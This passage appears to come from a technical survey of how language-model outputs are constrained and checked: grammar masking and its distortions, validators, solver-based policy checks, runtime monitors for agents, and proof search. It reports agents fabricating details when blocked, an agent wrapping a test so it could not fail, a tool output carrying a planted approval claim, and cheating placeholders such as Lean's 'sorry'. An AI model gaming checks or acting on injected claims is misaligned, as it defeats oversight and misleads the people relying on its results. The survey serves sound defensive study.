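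Mistakes in this bookkeeping can break the guarantee or block good outputs. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, point out that the tool SynCode examines only the first two grammar symbols in each token, so it lets some invalid tokens through. Their own tool's component for splitting text into symbols rejects some valid text when a character spans several tokens. They also found that SynCode's SQL grammar lacked the operator NOT, so a model using it could not write a query that needed NOT.

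### How masking distorts the probabilities

A mask takes account of whether a permitted completion exists, but not of how likely the model is to write one. This changes which permitted outputs appear most often. What people usually want is the model's own distribution conditioned on validity. If L is the set of permitted outputs and p(x) is the model's probability for a whole output x, this is

p(x | valid) = p(x) / Σ_{y ∈ L} p(y) for x in L, and 0 for every other output.

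Any two permitted outputs then keep the relative odds that the unrestricted model gave them.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with five-digit binary strings. A string that starts with 0 must continue with 0s, while a string that starts with 1 can continue in any way. This permits 17 strings, namely 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Suppose the model chooses 0 and 1 with equal probability at every step. Each of the 32 strings then has probability 1/32, and conditioning on validity gives each permitted string a probability of 1/17, or about 5.9%.

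Masking makes the model output 00000 half the time. Both 0 and 1 can begin a permitted string, so the mask blocks neither, and the model starts with 0 in half of all runs. After that, the mask blocks every 1, so the output has to be 00000. Each of the other 16 permitted strings has probability 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32, the same as without a mask. Masking therefore moves the 15 forbidden strings' combined probability of 15/32 to 00000.

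The same thing can happen in ordinary code. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to complete a call to a function that computes the rank of a matrix, using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. The unrestricted model gives a probability of 57.44% to "matrix_rank", which doesn't exist in that version, and 19.21% to the correct function, "linalg.matrix_rank". The mask allows "matrix", since other function names begin that way, and then blocks "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability at that point. This makes "matrix_power", an unrelated function, the most likely output, raising its probability from 0.20% to 57.70%. The correct function rises only to 20.12%, though conditioning on validity would give it at least 45%.

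### Correcting the distortion

The remedy is to weight each token by the chance that it leads to a permitted output. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, write this chance as Φ(t | x), the probability that the model, left to write freely after x and t, ends up with a permitted output. The corrected distribution is

p(t | x, valid) = p(t | x) Φ(t | x) / Σ_{u ∈ V(x)} p(u | x) Φ(u | x)

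For the binary strings, Φ is 1 after a first digit of 1, since every continuation is permitted, and 1/16 after a first digit of 0, since only one of the sixteen continuations is permitted. Multiplying these by the model's probability of 1/2 for each digit gives 1/2 and 1/32, which rescale to the correct probabilities of 16/17 and 1/17. Plain masking amounts to setting Φ to 1 for every permitted token. Nie and colleagues prove that masking gives the right distribution at a step exactly when Φ is the same for all tokens permitted at that step.

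Computing Φ means adding up the probabilities of all permitted continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. For context-free grammars in general, computing Φ exactly is #P-hard, even for a very simple language model that ignores context. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

The distortion can be almost total. Nie and colleagues measured it by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. For strings of balanced brackets written by the model Qwen3-8B, the distance between the masked and desired distributions was 0.996. This case is extreme because the unrestricted model would write a permitted string only about once in ten million attempts. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 permitted outputs, the distance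 was between 0.17 and 0.68. Speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject, does not change the distortion.

One exact method that doesn't need Φ is to let the model write freely, check the finished output, and start again if it isn't permitted. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the accepted outputs follow the desired distribution, but that the number of attempts has no limit. The binary strings need fewer than two attempts on average, whereas the bracket strings would need about ten million. Most work from 2025 and 2026 therefore tries to approximate the desired distribution with less computation.

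*AdapTrack* lets the software go back and change an earlier token. When most of the probability after "matrix_" lies on a forbidden token, the software lowers its estimate of Φ for "matrix" and usually returns to that point to choose again. In the PyTorch example, this reduces the probability of "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. The method produced up to 361% more correct completions than plain masking on a test that Li, Li and colleagues built to provoke the problem, and up to 39% more on similar cases from real code. On the general programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, the largest gains were 7.8% and 6.4%, which suggests that the distortion causes far fewer errors in everyday code.

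Özgü and colleagues estimate Φ in advance. Their tool, SHIM, collects 1,000 unrestricted outputs for each grammar and records the parser's position at every token and whether the finished output was permitted. It then fits a small statistical model that predicts validity from the parser's position and the next token. They tested it on 14 grammars from a program-synthesis benchmark, whose outputs are formulas about fixed-length strings of bits. SHIM's output was four to five times closer to the desired distribution than masking's, as measured by KL divergence. The simpler version of SHIM took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, an older method that learns from its failed attempts. Under a full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output. The tests used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and included only four SQL queries, and SHIM did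 worse than masking on one of the four.

Φ can be computed exactly when the set of permitted outputs is small or simple enough to enumerate. In one of the bracket tests by Nie and colleagues, exact values cut the distance from 0.418 to 0.014. Looking one token ahead slowed generation very little, but it cut the distance only to 0.359 and made results worse for some JSON formats. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) replaces the language model with a simpler statistical model for which the sum is manageable. It uses the result to guide several drafts at once, dropping the unpromising ones. The method also guarantees a permitted output within any given token limit and needs far fewer drafts than the same procedure guided by masking.

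Another approach is to train the model to suit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for permitted outputs to which the original model assigns high probability and from which the original model can reconstruct the input. On three tasks, including sorting scientific texts into categories, the trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than models without this training under the same grammar, with no extra computation per output. The training changes the model's distribution instead of restoring it, so it suits people who want better answers more than people who need probabilities faithful to the original model.

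### Time per token

A simple implementation would run the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Real tools avoid much of this by preparing part of the answer in advance, but their speeds still differ enormously. Li, Dong and colleagues measured the average time for computing one mask with the vocabulary of Llama 3, which has 128,256 tokens. PSC is their own tool, and the times are in microseconds:

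| Tool | Java | SQL | JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 309,514 | 324,664 | 26,258 |
| GreatGramma | 21,403 | 20,955 | 8,556 |
| LLGuidance | 1,352 | 826 | 73 |
| PSC | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

At 0.3 seconds per token, XGrammar would add five minutes to the generation of a 1,000-token Java program. PSC needs only a few microseconds per token because it computes in advance which tokens each parser position allows. That preparation took 28 seconds and 3 GiB of memory for an average JSON schema, but 78 minutes and 255 GiB for SQL. It has to run only once for each pair of grammar and vocabulary, and other users can reuse the result.

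These figures depend on the set-up. In the JSON tests by Collura and colleagues, XGrammar took about as long as the unrestricted model, but it needed up to 20 seconds per token for SQL. The way the grammar is written also matters. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars permitting the same texts always give the same masks, but can require very different amounts of computation. For example, if a grammar for all strings of the letters a and b adds one letter at a time, the work per token stays constant. If it builds strings by joining two shorter ones, the work per token grows with the square of the length for a parser that keeps track of every possible reading.

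### From syntax to types and scope

Biagiola and colleagues cite a finding that about 94% of compilation errors in model-written TypeScript, a programming language for the web, break the rules on types, for instance by using text where the program needs a number. Only about 6% are purely syntactic. A context-free grammar can't enforce type rules, because whether a variable may appear at some point depends on what the program declared earlier.

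Li, Rahili and Zhao handle this with many small grammars that the software fills in as the program grows. The software records which variables exist at the current point and their types. Where the program needs a text value, the grammar for the next piece allows only quoted text and the variables and functions that yield text. They built this for sLua, a simplified version of the language Lua with strict types, and used it to generate rules for a video game. By also limiting the language and the functions available to it, they could guarantee that the scripts finish and run without errors. The guarantee does not cover the quality of the game rules.

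TypeScript is a much larger language, and the evidence on it conflicts. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) reports that type constraints more than halved compilation errors and consistently raised the share of programs that worked. Biagiola and colleagues tested the same method on the same six models, with ten runs per setting on HumanEval, and found that constraints usually lowered the share of working programs. At a low temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B passed all the tests on 82.3% of the problems without type constraints and 72.3% with them. For some weaker models, the constraints reduced compilation errors but didn't produce more working programs.

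They attribute this to the constraint software, which blocks some valid programs. It would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that the model wrote without constraints. For example, TypeScript lets a program call a function that it defines further down, but the software doesn't support this. In one task, the model tried to call "isPalindrome" before defining it. The software blocked the name after "is", so the model wrote "isNaN", an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated itself until it reached the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds.

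### When constraints help accuracy

Biagiola and colleagues tested constraints on TOML because its grammar is simple enough to build a complete constraint and then remove features one at a time. The complete grammar raised the share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1% for the small model Gemma-2-2B, and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The newer Qwen-3-Coder-Next stayed at 62.5%. They then forbade the optional space before an equals sign, so the model had to write "foo= 1" instead of "foo = 1". Although the two mean the same thing, Qwen-3-Coder-Next's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%. Forbidding comments did no harm. Before relying on a grammar, a developer should therefore check whether it rejects any correct outputs that the model wrote without constraints.

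Asking for a particular format may also make a model less accurate. *The Format Tax* (2026) finds this effect in most open-weight models, with or without masking, although recent closed models seem to no longer have the problem. Letting the model reason in ordinary prose first, then put its answer into the required format, recovers most of the lost accuracy.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues argue in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) that the losses earlier studies attributed to masking came mostly from differences in prompts and formats. They prove that masking the answer can't lower the probability of the correct answer when the prompt and the reasoning are held fixed. Rescaling divides the probability of each permitted token by a number no greater than 1, so no permitted output becomes less likely. The proof assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer and that an answer in the wrong format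 is incorrect. The first assumption fails for a program that must call "isPalindrome" early.

This result is compatible with the distortion described above, because it compares masking with a single unrestricted attempt. In the binary example, masking makes no permitted string less likely. But 16 of the 17 stay at 1/32, while discarding invalid strings and trying again until one is valid would raise each to 1/17. Someone who can make several attempts may therefore do better without a mask.

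Experiments on eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters are consistent with the proof. When the prompt and format were the same, masking maintained or improved accuracy. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that used known facts about the answer, such as its type or length. Li, Dong and colleagues saw a similar pattern with JSON. For Llama 3.2 1B, a general JSON grammar raised the share of correct records from 55.6% to 56.6%, while a grammar for the specific schema raised it to 68.7%. For the much smaller Gemma 3 270M, the schema grammar raised the share from 28.3% to 56.6%.

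## Checking a finished answer or action, and responding to a failure

Once a model has finished an output, software can check properties that a grammar can't express, such as whether a program gives the right results or whether a refund follows from an airline's rules. The developer has to decide what to do with outputs that fail.

### Validators and tests

A format validator reads a finished output and rejects it if it lacks the required form. It can check actions as well as text. A model working as an agent acts by writing tool calls, each of which names a piece of software and the values to pass to it. A validator can compare each call with the tool's schema. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) placed a checker between agents and their tools in customer-service tests. Of the 1,702 calls it stopped, 551 failed this basic check, nearly all of them from agents trying to use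 tools on the customer's own device.

For code, the usual check is an example-based test, which gives one input and the expected output. For example, a sorting function that receives [1, 3, 2] must return [1, 2, 3]. A property-based test instead states a rule that should hold for every input, and testing software generates the inputs. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, illustrates this with Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Hypothesis generates lists of whole numbers, runs the sorting function on each, and checks that the result is in ascending order. It reports any list that breaks the rule as a counterexample. This rule covers only order, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass unless a second rule checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

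Property-based tests don't need a list of right answers. If one function encodes data and another decodes it, encoding and then decoding should return the original. If a program has a fast version and a slow one, both should return the same output for the same input.

Models can now propose such rules themselves. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages. The agent wrote tests for properties that the code is supposed to have and reported failures that looked like real bugs. It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn at random from the top 80% as ranked by a model, and judged 56% valid and 32% both valid and worth reporting. One real bug was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that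 should never return negative numbers sometimes did.

A failed test may mean that the rule is wrong rather than the code. The agent assumed that a function for the date of Easter should always return a Sunday, but for some years it returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also handles the older Julian calendar. A test can also pass when the code is wrong. In one run, the agent wrapped a test in code that caught every error, so the test couldn't fail. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapping, the test failed and exposed a bug.

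Sometimes a developer has a description of the task but no expected outputs and no obvious rule to check against. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, generate inputs from the description, run the program on them, and ask a model whether each pair of input and output fits the description, without showing it the code. In their example, a program has to name the winner of a coin game in which Alice moves first. A model given the code followed its faulty logic and accepted the program, while a model given only the task, the input and the output "Bob" rejected the output because Alice should have won. The method discards inputs that crash the program, so a program that crashes on a few valid inputs can still pass.

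Ordinary code can also check some requirements on text. A program counts words more reliably than a model does, but a requirement about tone needs a model's judgement. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) combines both kinds of test and uses a solver to reach the overall verdict. It attributes its 23 false acceptances to GPT-4.1 altering the text while passing it to the checking program, which then tested the altered version. Software should pass the output to the checker directly instead of having a model copy it.

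### Comparing an answer with written rules

If a prose answer makes claims about clear rules, software can translate the claims and the rules into logic and compare them with an SMT solver. The rules become a set of formulas M. A language model then separates each question and answer into premises P, the facts taken for granted, and a conclusion C, the claim being made. The solver checks whether M, P and C can all be true together, and whether M and P can be true while C is false.

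Suppose an airline refunds a ticket exactly when the flight leaves at least five hours late and the passenger doesn't travel:

refund ↔ (delay ≥ 5 ∧ ¬travelled)

A chatbot tells three passengers that they are entitled to a refund.

| Facts the passenger gives | Could a refund be due? | Could it not be due? | The chatbot's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours late, didn't travel | Yes | No | Follows from the policy |
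| Three hours late, didn't travel | No | Yes | Contradicts the policy |
| Six hours late | Yes | Yes | Left open |

The third claim depends on whether the passenger travelled. The solver can return one example of each case, which the chatbot can use to decide what to ask.

The verdicts depend on the exact wording of the rule. If the policy said that a passenger who meets both conditions gets a refund, but not that nobody else does, the second claim would also be left open, because another rule might allow the refund. Real policies are often vague on such points. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) reports that Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether this also covers passengers who went on to travel. A solver can't settle that, so a person has to decide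 which rule to write down.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a checker of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. An and colleagues, most of whom work there, describe its steps:

1. A model splits a policy document into passages and translates each into variables and rules. Software then merges variables that have similar meanings.
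2. The customer reviews the result. This step is optional, and software helps by pointing out contradictory rules and generating test cases.
3. When a chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the exchange into premises and conclusions. A solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning. By default all three must agree, or the service reports the translation as ambiguous.
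4. The solver compares the premises and conclusion with the policy and reports the claim as "valid", "invalid" or "satisfiable", which correspond to the three rows above. If the premises themselves contradict the policy, it reports "impossible".

The service doesn't block anything. The customer's own software receives the verdict, with the rules or examples behind it, and decides what to do.

One example of the solver's strength involves a park where admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. Visitors can buy credits at 60 cents for a dollar's worth, but anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The price is $35.75 without credits, but with $15 of credits the total falls to about $35.34, despite the smaller discount. The solver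 found both cases and marked the claim as open, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 wrongly judged that the chatbot's answer followed from the policy.

A solver can apply rules correctly and still give a wrong result, because the rules may have been mistranslated from the policy. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers who don't take a flight that operated get no refund, but exceptions listed later cover some cases, including people denied boarding. The translated policy kept both rules but didn't make the second an exception to the first. When a chatbot correctly said that a passenger who had been denied boarding was due a refund, the service reported the premises as "impossible".

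A verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may mark this statement as valid.

### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. Neither announcement defines accuracy. In the paper by An and colleagues, the measure that exceeds 99% is soundness, which they define as 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals.

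They tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. The answer was right in 1,131 of these and wrong in 558. The service approved 169 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Ten out of 1,689 is 0.6%, hence 99.4% soundness. The same results give very different figures for other questions a buyer might ask:

- Of the answers it approved, 5.6% were wrong.
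- Of the wrong answers, it approved 1.8%.
- Of the right answers, it approved only 14.9%.
- Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that were correct, was 42.4%.

A checker that rejected every answer would score 100% on this measure of soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report the share of right answers approved. They chose it because their customers mainly want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. That is reasonable, but someone reading an approved answer needs to know what share of approved answers are wrong, which was 5.6% for the service. Three language models acting as judges, with an answer approved only when all three agreed, did only slightly worse at 7.6%, and they approved more than twice as many right answers.

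These tests used policies that nobody had reviewed after translation. For Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human review raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut the number of wrong answers approved from 2 to 0 out of 18. However, the reviewers saw some of the test questions while they worked, and 62 questions are too few to establish that the rate of wrong approvals is near zero. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

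*PL-Guard* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in a system that screens for unsafe answers. A model estimates how likely each relevant fact is to be true, and a logic program applies the rules to those probabilities. On one benchmark, the system let through unsafe answers in 0.5% of cases, compared with 6.0% for a model acting as judge, but it also refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 5.2% for the judge.

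### RvLLM

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, built a research system in which an expert writes the rules by hand. The expert first defines conditions, each with a description in plain English. One might be ChewGum(x), "a person x consumes or attempts to consume chewing gum or bubble gum". Rules then link the conditions, as in this one from Singapore's railway regulations:

InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)

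RvLLM works in four stages. A language model reads the scenario and the answer, lists the people and objects in them, and marks each condition as true, false or unknown. A program then rewrites the rules in a simple form with one conclusion each. Next, it applies every rule whose conditions are met, and repeats this until it reaches a contradiction or nothing new follows. For example, if Alex is chewing gum on a train, the rule against this implies that he isn't chewing gum, and the contradiction shows that he has broken the rule. Finally, if the program has derived a new claim, it queries the model that gave the original answer about whether the claim is true.

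The last stage lets RvLLM detect arithmetic mistakes without doing arithmetic. Suppose a model's output states that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. Under the rule that multiplying both sides by a positive number preserves the order, this implies that 151.2 is greater than 152. RvLLM then queries the model on whether the second inequality is true, and if the answer is no, the model's two answers contradict each other.

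In the railway test, thirteen models read 304 short scenarios, of which 280 contained a violation. Adding RvLLM raised the share of violations caught by between 15.7 and 50.2 percentage points. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 37.0% to 87.2%. Part of the improvement comes from how Zhang, Lee and colleagues combined the two verdicts. They counted a violation as caught if either the model or RvLLM reported it, so adding RvLLM could never lower this share. RvLLM could add false alarms but not remove them, and it added some for six of the thirteen models. With just 24 harmless scenarios, one extra false alarm raises the false alarm rate by about four percentage points, so the test is a poor measure of how often RvLLM would flag harmless scenarios.

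The stage in which a model reads the text is again the weak point. Qwen 2.5 7B failed to translate any of 100 questions about which of two numbers was larger. The other limit is that the rules are incomplete. A researcher took three days to write rules for 31 of the 53 railway regulations. For school-level problems on inequalities, three sets of rules caught at most 52.2% of any model's wrong solutions, because many of the errors broke no written rule.

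### Rules for sequences of actions

A wrong answer can be corrected before anyone relies on it, but a payment or a cancelled booking may be hard to undo. Developers therefore place a runtime monitor between an agent and its tools. The monitor checks each action against rules and can stop it before it takes effect.

Many such rules concern order. The earlier rule that no access may happen before authentication describes a whole sequence, but a monitor knows only the past. Rewritten for a monitor, it becomes

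access → ONCE authenticate

When the agent attempts access, the log must already contain an authentication. LeanGuard, the system built by Sankar and colleagues, has two more operators of this kind. PREVIOUS refers to the last relevant event. SINCE requires a condition to have held continuously since some earlier event, for example that an order has not changed since the customer approved it.

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permission covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and all the information needed to decide is present. If the order's status is missing, it refuses the call. It takes its facts from the company's database and its own log, never from the agent. In one example, a tool's output contains a planted claim that the customer has already approved a payment. LeanGuard ignores the claim because its log contains no approval.

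The team proved in Lean that the monitor's decisions match the formal meaning of its rules for every possible history. The trusted base also includes the database, the assumption that every consequential action passes through the monitor, and the rules themselves. The rules, which a model drafted and people corrected, cover only the parts of the benchmark's policies that a check on tool calls can enforce.

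Five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data when they ran without the monitor, and none when they ran with it. A judging model that read the original plain-language policy still found a breach in 6.5% of the monitored conversations, compared with 9.7% without a monitor. Some of these reported breaches are probably the judge's mistakes, and others concern requirements that no formal rule covered.

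A monitor that is too strict prevents useful work. In a separate test of attacks on agents, LeanGuard did not permit the agents to change any data. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) automates more of the rule-writing. A model turns an agent's instructions into access rules, a program looks for contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second model compares the rules with the original text. The first model may mistranslate the instructions, which is a risk with any specification that a model writes.

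Most monitors check one action at a time, so they can't detect that a permitted action will lead to a violation several steps later. ProbGuard, one of the systems in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, uses records of past runs to estimate how likely each situation is to end in a violation, and warns when the probability gets too high. In driving simulations it gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning without false alarms, and in household tasks it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. It needs records from the same setting, and a warning means only that a violation is likely.

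### Blocked actions and completed tasks

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that an agent finishes the job safely. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this with τ-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They ran two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 tasks, three times in each of three set-ups. In the first, the agent's actions took effect at once. In the second, the same model also planned each step and checked each action, using general advice. In the third, the checking prompt also contained the company's rules. When the checker rejected an action, the agent got the reason and could try again, but after three rejections in one turn its last proposal took effect anyway.

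A task counted as safely completed if the database ended in the right state and an audit found no violation, such as acting without an identity check or without the customer's confirmation. The checker stopped 94.1% of the rule-breaking actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed in the shop, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were safely completed. The table compares the first and third set-ups.

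| Model and setting | Safely completed, no checker | Safely completed, checker with rules | All completed, no checker | All completed, checker with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Dantas and colleagues conclude that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes to the same goal. The agents often went ahead with made-up details instead of getting them from the customer or the records. But the table doesn't show that blocking caused this, because agents without a checker almost never finished safely either. It shows that this kind of checker barely helped. The checker was a prompted model, not a formal monitor, and Sah and colleagues note that such a checker struggles to trace where a detail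 came from. They propose a program that accepts an identifier only if it already appears in the session's records. Adding the checker also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

Dantas and colleagues rate their certainty in this finding as "Very Low", the lowest of four grades, meaning the true figures are likely to differ substantially. They give it this grade because it rests on one study of one narrow kind of task, with no confidence interval for the 94% or the 5%. They mention another benchmark on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following every safety rule, but that test involved no blocking.

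In LeanGuard's tests on a later version of the same benchmark, agents that received an explanation with each refusal completed 70.9% of tasks without any call that the formal rules forbid. These tests used different models and a different definition of a violation, so they don't refute the earlier study, but they do show that its 5% isn't a general limit on what monitored agents can achieve.

### Rejecting, repairing, retrying or asking a person

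The simplest response to a failed check is to reject the output without explanation. In LeanGuard's customer-service tests, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a monitor and 68.9% when the monitor rejected tool calls this way. Naming the broken rule and adding a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange", raised the completion rate to 70.9%. The explanation helped four of the five models, but the largest did worse.

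A program can also repair the output. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the program can reduce the amount to 40 and prove that the rules allow it. Sankar and colleagues tried this on recorded refusals and found a permitted change, usually within a few milliseconds, for 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of a wrong value. The proof shows that the new call is allowed but not whether the customer still wants it at 40, so someone has to specify in advance which changes preserve the customer's intention. Agent-C, another system in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, steers the model to a permitted call while the model is still writing. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

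A system can retry by sending the failure back to the model and checking its next attempt, as systems that search for formal proofs also do. An and colleagues tried this with answers about the policies of six businesses, and after three rounds the share that their checker approved rose from 9% to 46%. Many of the answers that improved had at first left out a condition, and the solver's examples revealed the omission.

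How far to trust an answer that passes after retries depends on how often the model is right as well as on the checker. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction a of the wrong ones, and each attempt is right with probability p. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

(1 − p)a / (p + (1 − p)a)

For a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers, this gives:

| Attempts that are right | Attempts accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong | Average attempts until one is accepted |
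|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 3% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31% | 6.9 |
| 1% | 6% | 83% | 16.8 |

In the last row, 10,000 attempts contain 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 100 right answers and 495 of the wrong ones, so 83% of the answers it accepts are wrong. With a single attempt, the user would receive a wrong answer about 5% of the time and usually no answer. If the system retries without limit until the checker accepts an answer, the user always receives one, but it is wrong 83% of the time.

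An average can hide this danger. A model that is right 60% of the time might get the same 60% of questions right on every attempt and the other 40% wrong on every attempt. If it tries each question once, about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong, as in the first row. If it retries until the checker accepts something, it eventually passes with a wrong answer on every question it can't get right, so 40% of the final answers are wrong. With a limit of three attempts, about 9% are wrong. These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next. If the model learned from the feedback how to satisfy the checker without getting closer to the truth, more of the accepted answers would be wrong.

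An and colleagues saw something similar with 14 questions that the source documents don't answer, so that no attempt could be right. Within ten rounds of revision, three checkers that relied on a language model's judgement approved an answer to all 14 questions. A checker that required three models to agree approved answers to 9, and Automated Reasoning checks approved an answer to 1. More attempts may also make no difference. In 28 of the conversations studied by Sah and colleagues, the agent was refused three times in a row for the same reason, and only one of those tasks succeeded.

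The remaining option is to ask a person, and how well that works depends on how many right answers the checker rejects. In the main test of Amazon's service, it withheld approval in 1,510 of its 1,689 decisions, and the answer was right in 64% of those. A company that sent all of those answers to its staff would have them reading about nine in ten. If the verdict is "left open", it is often cheaper to ask the customer for the missing fact, such as whether they took the delayed flight. Human reviewers are also imperfect. When two of the researchers on the Python study independently judged the same 50 bug reports, their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they had to discuss the disputed reports to reach a verdict.

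## Searching for a proof that the property holds

Repeated attempts are risky when a checker accepts some wrong answers. If the checker is sound, the fraction a in the formula above is zero, so every accepted answer is correct, no matter how many attempts came before it. Kleppmann considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The search can still fail to find a proof, or it can prove a specification too weak to be useful.

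### Proposing, checking and repairing

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use "vericoding" to mean having a model write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Their procedure is typical:

1. The software gives the model a file that contains the specification, with gaps where the program and its proof belong.
2. The model fills the gaps. The software inserts the model's text into the original file, so the model can't alter the specification.
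3. The software searches the text for known ways of cheating, such as Lean's "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile. It also runs the verifier on the whole file.
4. If both checks pass, the search has succeeded. Otherwise the model gets the error messages and its last attempt, and tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, usually five in these tests, the search stops.

The model can change both the program and the proof between attempts. If the specification doesn't mention speed, the model may replace a fast but intricate method with a slow one that is easier to prove correct. Some tasks also come with ordinary tests. Bursuc and colleagues hide these from the model and run them after the search is over, because the model could otherwise write a program that works only on the tests.

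### A loop invariant

Loops are hard for any verifier because the number of passes depends on the input. The Dafny program below finds the largest number in a list. In it, "requires" introduces the precondition and "ensures" introduces the postcondition. The length of the list is written |nums|, and its first number is nums[0].

```
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
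  ensures m in nums
  ensures forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= m
{
  m := nums[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |nums|
    invariant m in nums
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> nums[k] <= m
  {
    if nums[i] > m { m := nums[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The variable i counts the numbers that the program has looked at, and m is the largest so far. A *loop invariant* is a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. Here it has three clauses: i is between 1 and the length of the list, m is in the list, and none of the first i numbers is larger than m. For the list [5, 3, 7] the values are:

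| Moment | i | m | Numbers looked at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After the first pass | 2 | 5 | 5, 3 |
| After the second pass | 3 | 7 | 5, 3, 7 |

To cover every list, the verifier reasons about one arbitrary pass instead of following them all. The proof has three parts:

- **Start.** The precondition guarantees a first number, and m equals it. So m is in the list, and the only number looked at so far isn't larger than m.
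- **Preservation.** Suppose the invariant holds and there is another number to look at. If that number is larger than m, it becomes the new m. It comes from the list, and it exceeds all the earlier numbers because they were no larger than the old m. If it isn't larger, m stays the same and the invariant covers one more number.
- **End.** The loop stops when i is no longer less than |nums|. The first clause says that i is at most |nums|, so the two are equal. "None of the first i numbers is larger than m" now covers the whole list, and together with "m is in the list" this is the postcondition.

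The argument is mathematical induction over the passes of the loop. Dafny also has to prove that the loop finishes. The loop does finish, because |nums| − i drops by one on each pass and can't go below zero.

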